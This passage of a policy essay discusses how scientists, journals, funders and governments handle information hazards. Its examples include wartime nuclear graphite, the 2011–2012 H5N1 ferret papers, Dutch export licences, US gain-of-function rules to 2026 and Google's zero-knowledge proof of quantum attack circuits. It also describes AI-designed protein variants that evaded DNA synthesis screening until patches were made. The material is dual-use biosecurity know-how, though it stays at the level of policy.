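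*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) rejects the idea that Germany gave up graphite because of Bothe's error. Bothe measured his graphite's neutron absorption at 9.2 millibarns, compared with about 3.2 for pure carbon. With modern data the same experiment gives 7.7, so his figure was about a fifth too high, but most of the excess over pure carbon was real. German graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

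Another German physicist identified the boron within months, and the army knew about it when it rejected graphite in February 1942. The army thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Coke, the raw material for graphite, was also desperately scarce because steelmakers needed it. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Even Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 was close to the truth "almost certainly by mistake", since a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

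Publishing the measurement might have led Bothe to suspect his graphite sooner, but it would not have given Germany better coke. The measurement is therefore weak evidence that scientists' secrecy kept Germany from a reactor. Pegram's decision was still reasonable, because he could not have known about Germany's coke supply. Turner's paper was probably the more valuable secret, since German physicists could have used its idea as a clue regardless of their graphite.

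### What one person can judge

Discoverers usually know best what they have found, how hard it was to find and who else has heard about it, but the physicists of 1939 were much less reliable about everything else.

The physicists misjudged what others knew. The French thought that scientists everywhere were racing to detect the neutrons, so silence seemed pointless to them, but only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. Turner and the Berkeley physicists made the opposite mistake and did not see what their results would mean to someone working on a bomb.

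Rewards also affected their judgement. The French needed priority to pay for their research, and young physicists needed publications to get jobs. Szilard saw this and suggested paying people who kept quiet before they had made a name for themselves. The same incentives still exist. Esvelt complains that they discourage scientists from seeking early advice, presumably because a colleague who hears about a plan could carry it out first.

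None of the physicists knew much about security. They could only guess whether a manuscript sent to Copenhagen would reach Berlin, or how far the Germans had got.

People can also overrate their own ideas, especially frightening ones. Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects to benefit the long-term future, has summarised the main writing on information hazards. It reports the argument that if someone without technical training thinks of a danger in a day, specialists have probably already thought of it and consider it trivial. Gregory Lewis replied that many criminals and terrorists are not specialists and might never think of it themselves. Both points seem right. An amateur's idea is unlikely to help a state weapons programme, but posting it online could still help a criminal or terrorist.

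### A procedure

The published advice for individuals is scattered, but most of it fits into six steps:

1. Pause before telling anyone or doing the next experiment.
2. Make a rough estimate of the hazard.
3. Consult one person who is both trustworthy and competent.
4. Describe the type of result before its content.
5. Keep a record of the decision and the reasons for it.
6. Move the decision up to people who know more and can bind more people.

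Pausing usually does little harm, though it seems pointless if a rival is about to publish. The holder should check whether a rival really is, since the French were mistaken about their competition. Lewis would allow someone to release a hazard first only in the rare case where they know another release is imminent, not merely possible. The holder should also decide when the pause will end, which may have to be within hours if patients are already ill.

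To make the estimate, Nonlinear repeats two questions from Convergence Analysis: how large an effect could the information have, and how many other people know it or soon will? If the effect is small, there is no need to worry. If it is large but the information is already common, it makes more sense to control materials or prepare defences than to keep quiet. But Esvelt argues that each citation of a published hazard still makes dangerous details a little easier to find.

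Working out the hazard in detail can also create a worse hazard. Nonlinear reports that Esvelt advises against trying to invent new threats. One of its reviewers objected that defenders will have blind spots if only malicious people think about such threats. That is a good reason for a few people with proper safeguards to do this work, but a graduate student with a worrying result needs only a rough idea of who could do harm and on what scale.

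The third step fails if the field has nobody to consult. Szilard was in roughly this position in 1935, when the people best qualified to judge his physics thought the idea was hopeless and knew little about weapons or secrecy. Dividing the question can help. A scientist in a neighbouring field may be able to judge whether the result is sound, and a biosafety officer or government science adviser may be able to judge whether the harm is plausible, without either hearing everything. A close friend who always agrees is not much use. If there is nobody to consult, the holder should skip to the last step rather than settle the matter alone.

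Someone with dangerous knowledge can first describe only the type of result, as the virologist Lind could in the earlier example, so that an adviser can decline to hear the rest. Esvelt suggests using imaginary technologies to make the general argument. But sometimes naming the type reveals nearly the whole secret. In 1939, a physicist who heard that "fission releases neutrons" would have learned most of what mattered. In such cases, the holder can describe only the possible harm and ask who is authorised to hear more.

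A written record protects the author's claim to have been first, as the date of receipt did under Weisskopf's plan, and it lets other people check the reasoning later. Memory is less reliable, as Szilard's recollection of his letter to Paris shows. But someone might steal the record or a court might demand it, so the holder can write down the date, the people told, the reasons and the date of the next review, and keep the method somewhere else or leave it out.

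The last step is hardest when the holder's employer wants to publish. Suppose Lind decides to submit her paper and her doctoral student thinks this is a terrible mistake. The student can object in writing, ask for a short delay and a review by the biosafety committee, and refuse to be named as an author. If the university hopes to profit from the publicity, its committee may not be independent enough, and the student can take the objection to the funder or the health ministry in confidence. Doing this could end the student's career, which is a good reason for institutions to offer a protected way to object.

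The student should not secretly destroy the samples. That would be a one-person veto, and the principle of conformity applies to vetoes as well as to publication. If competent people outside the laboratory have heard the objection and still favour publishing, the student should usually accept their decision, because the student's estimate is then probably the extreme one. The case is different if nobody would listen, or if the people who decided were hiding their own misconduct.

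A person can pass a decision up to someone outside the government. In 1940 the US government did not want to decide which papers to withhold. Breit had no legal power, but he could see papers from every laboratory and the editors listened to him.

### Whether to warn other people

A person who keeps a method secret still has to decide whether to tell anyone that the danger exists. A warning may lead people to build a defence, but it may also give an attacker the idea.

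The usual example is al-Zawahiri's message that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The Combating Terrorism Center article suggests he may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Someone allegedly later found a photograph of this in Afghanistan.

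The message is unusually good evidence because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to lie about where the idea came from. But it does not name Cohen, and American statements did not create the group's general interest in weapons of mass destruction. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* describes a manuscript by a purported member of the group's leading council, which says that the leaders first wanted such weapons to deter the United States and thought nuclear weapons would do this best. The warnings probably drew the group's attention to biological weapons, which looked cheaper.

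They did not make the weapons easier to build. Harmouch writes that al-Qaeda's scientists obtained anthrax strains and that only the US invasion stopped them. But the group's first specialist failed to get a dangerous strain, and the Combating Terrorism Center article says only that his successor might have been able to isolate one from infected cattle.

Cohen's warning also greatly exaggerated the danger. Anthrax is hard to produce and spread effectively, and a real release of that size might have killed few people or none. The least accurate part of such warnings was the suggestion that an attack would be easy, which was also what attracted al-Zawahiri. An accurate account of the difficulties would have alarmed the public less and given him less encouragement.

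People who favour warnings reply that nobody prepares for a danger they have not heard of. One argument in Nonlinear's collection is that open discussion helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders need a full list of possible threats and an attacker needs only one. Discussion can also bring money and cooperation to neglected problems. Attackers also learn from events that nobody can hide, such as pandemics. Harmouch notes that al-Qaeda's publications dwelt on the economic damage from COVID-19.

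This reply is strong for broad categories of danger but weaker for a specific new one. Lewis points out that an unsophisticated attacker may also learn from the list, and that much of the benefit of a warning comes from telling a few key people. Szilard, for example, was trying to keep fission research out of the journals when he and Albert Einstein warned the US government, which set up a uranium committee in response.

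A private warning can do more good than a public one if the recipients are likely to act on it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a public warning would prevent 1,000 expected deaths through better preparation but cause 400 by alerting attackers, for a net gain of 600. A private warning to a health ministry and vaccine makers might prevent 700 and cause 40, for a net gain of 660. But if there is an even chance that they will ignore it, the expected number of deaths prevented falls to 350 and the net gain to 310. The warner can improve on this by warning them privately first and going public only if they do nothing, if there is time.

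A private warning cannot work when too many people would have to change what they are doing. In 2024, scientists had to warn publicly about mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they wanted researchers everywhere to avoid creating it. A public warning should state what people need to do and include only enough about the danger for them to take it seriously.

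## Journals, funders and review boards as decision-makers

A scientist who refers a decision to a higher authority usually reaches a funder, a university committee or a journal editor before anyone in government. Each of them sees the work at a different time and with different information.

| Stage | Who decides | What they can do | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | The agency, charity or company that pays | Refuse the money, or attach conditions to the experiment and its publication | The question and the planned method |
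| Approval | The institution's safety or security committee | Require changes, or forbid the work on its premises | The plan, the laboratory and the people |
| During the work | The same committee and the funder | Halt the project | Early results, if the researchers report them |
| Submission | Editors, referees and any board they consult | Ask for changes, redact or refuse | The full result |

### Why a decision at publication comes late

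By the time an editor receives a manuscript about an altered virus, the virus is already in a laboratory freezer and the students who made it know how to make it again. Rejecting the paper removes neither the virus nor that knowledge. The researchers have also spent years on the work and need the paper for their careers, so they are likely to resist the decision or try another journal.

By the time a manuscript has been through journal and government review, many people will have read it. If each person who knows a result has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 3% with three people and 26% with 30. Co-authors, referees, editors and a government board can easily add up to 30.

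A public dispute at this stage also draws attention to the result, and Lewis and colleagues add that it can reward scientists who want notoriety or citations.

Deciding before the research is done is difficult because nobody knows the result yet. The committees that approved the mousepox experiment did not foresee a virus that killed vaccinated animals. Suppose one in every 100 worrying proposals would lead to something dangerous. A funder that can't tell which one must either refuse all 100, losing 99 harmless studies, or accept the danger.

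Conditions on a grant can reduce this problem. The researchers might agree to stop and report if they get a certain kind of result, and not to circulate a manuscript until someone has reviewed it. They would then accept the limits before they had a paper to lose. But a funder can set conditions only for results that someone anticipated, so journals will still receive some papers with results that no one did.

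### The H5N1 papers

The best-known late decision concerned H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. A strain that spread easily might have caused a pandemic far worse than that of 1918, though probably not human extinction.

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, wanted to know whether H5N1 could become airborne. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed to fund the work four or five years before it became controversial. The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, which includes an interview with the Dutch political scientist Koos van der Bruggen, describes the rules Fouchier had to follow. His laboratory upgraded its containment, and nobody told him he had broken any rule. He had also sat on the advisory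 board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. But van der Bruggen thinks people had not yet realised how much keeping a virus in a laboratory differs from deciding what to publish about it.

In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, and the press covered the story. He had submitted a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who also had NIH funding, had reached a similar conclusion by a different method and submitted his paper to *Nature*.

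The manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert panel that advises the US government on dual-use research. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* says the journals' editors asked for the board's opinion, while the board says the government gave it the task. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal authority to stop the papers or order changes.

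In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as a "non-binding" recommendation, in the words of NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), and began looking for a secure way to give the details to people who needed them. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), the editors would consider omitting the data only if flu researchers and the people who track outbreaks could still get them.

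In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on research into how H5N1 spreads between mammals. They later extended it, and it lasted until January 2013. The moratorium gave governments time to talk, but both teams had already finished the disputed experiments.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. By then the authors had answered questions at a World Health Organization meeting and revised their papers. The board questioned them, heard from editors, flu specialists and public health officials, and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

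The majority thought that the revised papers would not help anyone do harm in the near future, because the viruses did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. One author had explained that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into their airways. New field evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous natural strains and prepare vaccines. The majority also worried that other countries might stop cooperating on flu if the United States appeared to be hiding information that could protect them.

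From the same data, the six dissenters concluded that Fouchier's altered virus looked as harmful as the original, and that his paper would immediately help someone who wanted to make it. They also doubted the benefits. They thought wild viruses might evolve differently, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract people from more important ones, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain before it travelled.

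*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board reversed its position partly because it had better information. Kawaoka, quoted in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, believed the board had come to understand what the work meant for public health. An author supplied the point about the ferrets, so the board might have been less alarmed in December if it had clarified that point first.

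But the board's options had also changed. In December it could advise redaction while officials worked on a way to give qualified people the missing details. In March officials told the board they still had not found one, so redaction would have kept the details from defenders as well as attackers. The board did not say in its report that this decided the vote, but it called the need for such a system critical.

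The two-to-one majority was also less secure than it looks, because the board would have split evenly if three of the 12 had changed sides. In its later report, NSABB acknowledged that these assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

### The Dutch export licence

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. Many officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper, but no law let them do so directly. According to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, they saw an export licence as their only option. European Union rules control the export of certain goods and knowledge that have both peaceful and weapons uses, and the government applied these rules to the manuscript. The Trench reports that Fouchier could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he had not obtained a licence.

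Fouchier applied for an export licence under protest, and the government granted it in April 2012. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court to overturn the licence requirement. The export rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier maintained that his work was fundamental, although at other times he had described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government, citing international commitments against the spread of weapons. Similar studies would also need a permit in future, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. It held that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Erasmus had already received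 a licence.

This left Dutch scientists without a clear rule. As Van der Bruggen reads it, someone who thinks the requirement is unlawful must go to court before applying for a licence, which could delay a paper for years. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the export control system still applied and that officials weighed each case on its merits.

Export law is also poorly suited to judging scientific papers. Van der Bruggen noted that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though people abroad could read it within minutes. Fouchier had announced his main finding to an international audience before anyone mentioned a licence. The distinction between fundamental and applied research is a poor guide to danger, since a discovery made out of curiosity can be just as useful to an attacker.

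### Screening by journals since 2003

Journals had agreed to watch for dangerous papers long before the H5N1 studies. In February 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals issued a joint statement on publication and security. They accepted that an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper would do more harm than good. In that case, they agreed, the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it. Each journal had to work out how to find these papers and how much harm was too much.

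Journals and review boards are known to have withheld findings, or advised withholding them, in very few cases. In 2005 the NSABB reviewed two manuscripts on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and supported open publication. In 2011 it advised redacting the H5N1 papers, a step it called unprecedented. The toxin H redaction, apparently the first in the life sciences, came ten years after the editors' statement. The *PLOS* committee that reviewed the horsepox paper allowed its publication.

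The public record doesn't show whether dangerous manuscripts are rare or editors miss most of them, because editors can refuse a paper without announcing it. Rarity makes screening hard. Suppose a publisher receives 20,000 papers a year, two of them dangerous, and its editors notice 90% of dangerous papers and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. They will flag about 202 papers, of which fewer than two, on average, are dangerous. Specialists could examine all 202, but after clearing the first hundred they may well start to assume that the rest are harmless.

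Editors can find referees who understand an experiment, but they don't normally receive classified briefings on who might want to repeat it. A journal that suspects a problem therefore has good reason to consult a body like the NSABB, although this can take a long time, as it did in the H5N1 case.

### American policy from 2012 to 2026

In June 2007, the NSABB proposed a system for catching dual-use problems early. Successive administrations had not officially responded when the H5N1 dispute began in late 2011, according to *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. In the same week as the board's second H5N1 meeting, the government released a policy requiring federal agencies to review the relevant research they funded. A 2014 policy added duties for universities and other institutions.

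In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and flu samples, the White House suspended new grants for "gain-of-function" research on flu and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties. Most of it is routine, but the disputed experiments could make a germ more dangerous to people.

A 2017 policy replaced the suspension with review by a panel at the health department. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that the panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It also reports that the panel was never sent work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan that it should have reviewed. If that is right, the weak point was the referral of projects to the panel.

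In 2024 the government combined these rules in a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The university association COGR warned that the policy "vastly" increased the number of organisms and experiments needing review. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to write new rules. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff saw the 2024 policy, write that the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it.

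The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year and was issued on 20 July. It bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Work on a biological agent falls into this category if it could seriously harm society and it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one.

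Research that might have such an outcome can still receive funding after review. The lead scientist first states in writing whether the proposal falls into this category. If it does, the scientist and a committee of at least five people at the same institution analyse the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid a prohibited result. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, aiming to do so within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of prohibited research, the scientist must stop it and notify the funder within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

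The policy puts the main decision at the start, as the NSABB had recommended, and adds a check for unexpected results. It covers information as well as organisms. The serious harms it describes can include an information hazard, and the safeguards it lists for a research plan include warning publishers before submitting a manuscript. Journals remain free to decide, since the policy only suggests that they consider stricter review for these papers.

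The policy does not cover some work that could produce hazardous information. Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, is exempt from the ban unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. American companies without federal funding do not have to comply, though the government encourages them to, so privately funded work like the horsepox project could still avoid review.

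Reviewers can also ignore an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely. They have to consider only outcomes that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". The mousepox team thought a lethal virus was possible but unlikely, so a similar proposal might pass without review and come to light only through the 24-hour rule. For an existential-scale hazard, most of the expected harm may come from such unlikely outcomes.

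Some of the rules remained unsettled in late 2026. In one passage, the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance; in another, it gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. Projects that NIH had already flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until both the guidance and the national review body exist. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) separately proposes to extend the agency's older laboratory safety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards and to strengthen local biosafety committees.

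Critics fear that the policy will stop harmless work. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In the same article, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, worries that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of Lewis and colleagues' paper, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology objects that it will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

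In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a health department summary, the government answers that one clear standard has replaced several subjective ones and that officials do not intend to impede basic research or its publication. The standard is simpler in form, but it still depends on the interpretation of phrases such as "significant negative societal consequences". The vague wording and a possible five-year loss of funding give universities a strong reason to drop any doubtful research, much as the wartime patent agencies tended to be cautious.

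### The Dutch and German alternatives

After the H5N1 dispute, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a small permanent commission that scientists could consult at any stage about security and politics, subjects on which few biologists are expert. Scientists would have kept the main responsibility for their work. In October 2014 the Dutch government declined, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. According to The Trench, the Academy regretted this because dual-use questions go beyond exports and both offices belong to the government.

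Dutch and American officials therefore have power at opposite ends of a project. An American agency can refuse funding before an experiment begins, but it has little power over anyone who doesn't need the money. Dutch export control applies regardless of who funds the work, but it affects publication only once there is something to publish. The Academy's commission could have helped in between if scientists had chosen to ask.

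Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences set up a joint committee in 2014 that makes recommendations on security-relevant research and helps universities carry them out, according to *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research*. An advisory committee suits a country whose constitution protects freedom of research, but it can do little if a university ignores its recommendations.

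### Competence and independence

The most common criticism of all these bodies is that their reviewers come from the field they judge. The reviewers share the field's blind spots and may have an interest in leniency, because a strict precedent could hurt their own next grant application. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, gives the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as an example. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and biological warfare was not on the agenda. Although the scientists had kept to their own moratorium, the conference's attendance and agenda raised the suspicion that they had acted mainly to avoid stricter rules from outside.

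Scientists reply that outsiders cannot assess the work. The H5N1 case partly supports this. To judge the danger, the board had to understand how the virus affected ferrets and what that implied for people, and one of the scientists under review provided an important clarification. A panel of lawyers and ethicists would have struggled to know what to ask.

Specialist knowledge did not produce agreement. The 18 voting members disagreed about whether Fouchier's virus was as harmful as the original, which is a scientific question. They also disagreed about how soon the findings would help disease surveillance, which depends as much on how health services work as on virology. Virologists have no special authority on how much risk the public should bear for a given benefit, because that is not a technical question.

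It therefore makes sense for specialists to testify on what an experiment shows and how hard it would be to repeat, and for a more mixed group to vote. The new American review body partly follows this model. Its members are to come from fields including microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and public health, and intelligence agencies can contribute information. Members must have no conflicts of interest, though the usual test may not exclude someone whose whole field would benefit from a lenient decision.

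The university committees that do the first analysis have limited independence, because they prepare it with the scientist who wants the grant and the university receives the money. The government encourages the committees to include local residents but does not require it. The national body is more removed from the laboratory but more exposed to political pressure, because federal funding agencies create it and the president's office has the final say over how agencies carry out the policy. A president could influence its work to suppress an embarrassing line of research or protect a favoured one.

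### Speed and consistency

Nine months passed between Fouchier's talk in Malta and the publication of his paper, and the Dutch courts took more than three years to reach a decision that settled little. A delay of several months may do little harm if the danger is remote, but in an epidemic it could lead to deaths. The 30-day American procedure allows for emergencies only if the head of a research department or agency, or a representative, asks for it, so a scientist with an urgent warning must first persuade an official. Scientists whose projects NIH suspended in 2025 had waited more than a year for a procedure that could clear them.

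Slow decisions would be easier to accept if decision-makers treated similar cases alike. In 2005 the NSABB supported open publication of the work on reconstructing the 1918 virus. The 2026 policy bars federal agencies from funding the reconstruction of an extinct virus that could seriously harm society. The government may have good reasons for changing its view, including cheaper and better laboratory tools, but a funding ban cannot withdraw the 1918 papers, which anyone can still read.

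After the H5N1 case, the NSABB tried to make later decisions more predictable. It named four features that might justify restricting a flu paper: a strain capable of substantial harm, a near-term risk, a lack of effective countermeasures, and findings that someone could misuse with little further information and readily available skills and materials. Reviewers still have to judge each feature, and the board accepted that one could outweigh the rest, so two panels could apply the list honestly and disagree.

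Publishing the reasons for past decisions would help later panels more than a longer list would. The new American body must report each year on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. A panel can explain a decision quite fully without releasing what it has decided to protect. The board's 2012 report, for example, gave the vote and the arguments on both sides but left out the disputed methods.

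## Sharing with some people and not with others

The board that reviewed the H5N1 papers had to choose between publishing them in full and withholding the details from everyone, including people working on defenses. Scientists and companies have since tried several ways of giving access to some people and not others. Each needs a gatekeeper, who may be the discoverer, an outside body or a company, and each works only until the people left out can get the same thing elsewhere.

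### Redaction, deadlines and stages

Redaction stops only readers who could not work out the missing part themselves. More capable readers learn from the published conclusion that there is something to find, and roughly where to look. Defenders also lose access to the missing part unless someone keeps it and answers their requests. Arnon took on that role himself for toxin H, and the CDC waited more than two years for his strain.

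Computer security researchers who find a flaw usually prefer to warn the software's maker privately, wait for a limited time and then publish. Because the researchers control the publication date, the maker has a reason to hurry. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, describe this approach as a compromise between people who wanted to tell nobody about a flaw and people who wanted to tell everybody. According to a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), best practice is to wait 30 days after a patch appears before publishing the technical details.

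A deadline does little good if the repair takes longer than the finder is willing to wait. Banks may need years to replace their encryption, and nobody can repair a weakness in the human immune system. The finder then has to publish while people are still exposed or keep extending the deadline, which eventually amounts to keeping the finding secret.

AI developers often release a model in stages. They may publish a weaker version first, or give the full one to a few organisations, and then widen access if nothing goes wrong. They learn something from a stage only if it lasts long enough for misuse to appear. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get OpenAI's new model first and paying customers "in the coming days". A malfunction may show up within a few days, but defenders would have little time to fix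 anything.

Managed access can last much longer. The gatekeeper has to decide who counts as legitimate, how to verify applicants' identities, and what to watch for afterwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, proposes such a system for AI tools used in biology in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), with stricter checks for riskier tools. One advantage over redaction is that the gatekeeper can see how people use the tool.

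### Proving a result exists without revealing it

Sometimes outsiders need to know only that someone has a result. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke printed his law of springs as an anagram, and two years later he gave the solution. Nobody could read the law in the meantime, but Hooke could prove that he had found it first.

Cryptographers call this a commitment and now make one with a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file or find a different file that matches it. The virologist Lind could publish the string for her manuscript today and the manuscript itself in five years, and anyone could check that the two matched. If she were committing only to the name of a virus, a reader could hash the name of every known virus until one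 matched, so she would first add a long random number to the file. A commitment protects her claim to priority, which removes one reason to publish quickly, but it does not show that the manuscript is correct.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim is true without revealing why. In a textbook example, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. The man puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ but still does not know which is red.

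Google's quantum researchers used a proof of this kind in March 2026. They had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven, who lead the research, estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a twentieth of the earlier figure. No existing machine could run it. Defenders needed the estimate to judge how soon to change their encryption, but not the circuit, which is the exact sequence of operations. After talking to the US government, Google published the estimate and a proof that it had such a circuit, but not the circuit itself, and urged other teams to do the same.

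According to Trail of Bits, Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit as input, tests it on 9,024 random cases, and counts the operations and qubits it uses. The proof shows that the program ran and that some circuit passed, without revealing the circuit. A circuit that gave wrong answers 1% of the time would have practically no chance of passing. One that was wrong once in 10,000 cases would pass about 41% of the time, but the attack can tolerate errors that rare.

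Two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's program to produce a false proof that passed Google's checks. The proof appeared to show a circuit that used none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google then fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected, but anyone who relies on a zero-knowledge proof also relies on the software around it.

The secret lasted about two months. In early June, the French researcher André Schrottenloher published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which showed how to build circuits that needed similar resources to Google's. By September, participants in an open competition had gone further. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) reports a circuit for the main step of the attack that uses 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million of the resource-intensive operations. Google's most compact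 circuit used 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million of these operations, although the two teams did not count in exactly the same way.

Craig Gidney, who had found Google's original improvement, concluded that the method had failed. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he gives three reasons to expect it to fail elsewhere too. First, announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and Google's paper directly caused the competition. Second, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Third, the announcement tells a ruthless government whom to threaten. He now thinks that "we should just publish openly."

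The first two reasons describe an attention hazard and an idea hazard, and they apply to almost any announcement that someone is withholding a result. But this case was a poor test of how long such a secret can last, because Google's team had published one of the main ingredients four months earlier in a paper on a different problem. Schrottenloher found it by reading the team's previous work. Symbolic Software (2026) called Google's approach reasonable in principle for a disclosure problem with no good precedent.

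More seriously, the method works only when a computer can check the claim. No program can confirm that a virus spreads between ferrets, so a biologist with a dangerous result has to show it to somebody to have it verified.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order check each request against lists of dangerous sequences. AI protein design tools can now change a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar, though the protein may still work the same way. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether screening would detect such proteins. As heise online's *Study* reports, they used an openly available AI tool to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins, ran them through four commercial screening systems, and found that thousands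 got past.

The team handled this the way security researchers handle a software flaw. They worked with four DNA synthesis companies to test the screening and develop patches, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page about the research. They published in *Science* only after new software was in use. The updated systems caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work, but the patch has no effect at companies that don't screen their orders.

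The authors still had to decide what to do with the variants and the code, which other researchers would need to check the work and improve the screening. They placed the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation in Geneva. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author, described the arrangement in a blog post. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material to the public when the risk declines, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft has given money to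 keep the scheme running.

This avoids several of the problems in the toxin H case. Defenders knew first, the discoverers do not handle requests themselves, and *Science* agreed to the arrangement before publication. However, IBBIS is not fully independent of the authors, because one of them, Tessa Alexanian, works there and the money comes from another author's employer. Since other journals may copy the scheme, it should regularly publish how many people apply, how many the committee refuses and how long applicants wait. Outsiders need those figures to judge whether the committee is too strict or too lax.

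The team could not have solved the problem by withholding the design tool, because anyone could already download it. Instead, they strengthened the checks that companies run on DNA orders. An attacker with a dangerous design still has to obtain the DNA, and a few companies can change their checks much faster than anyone can recall a program from the internet.

### Grading biological data

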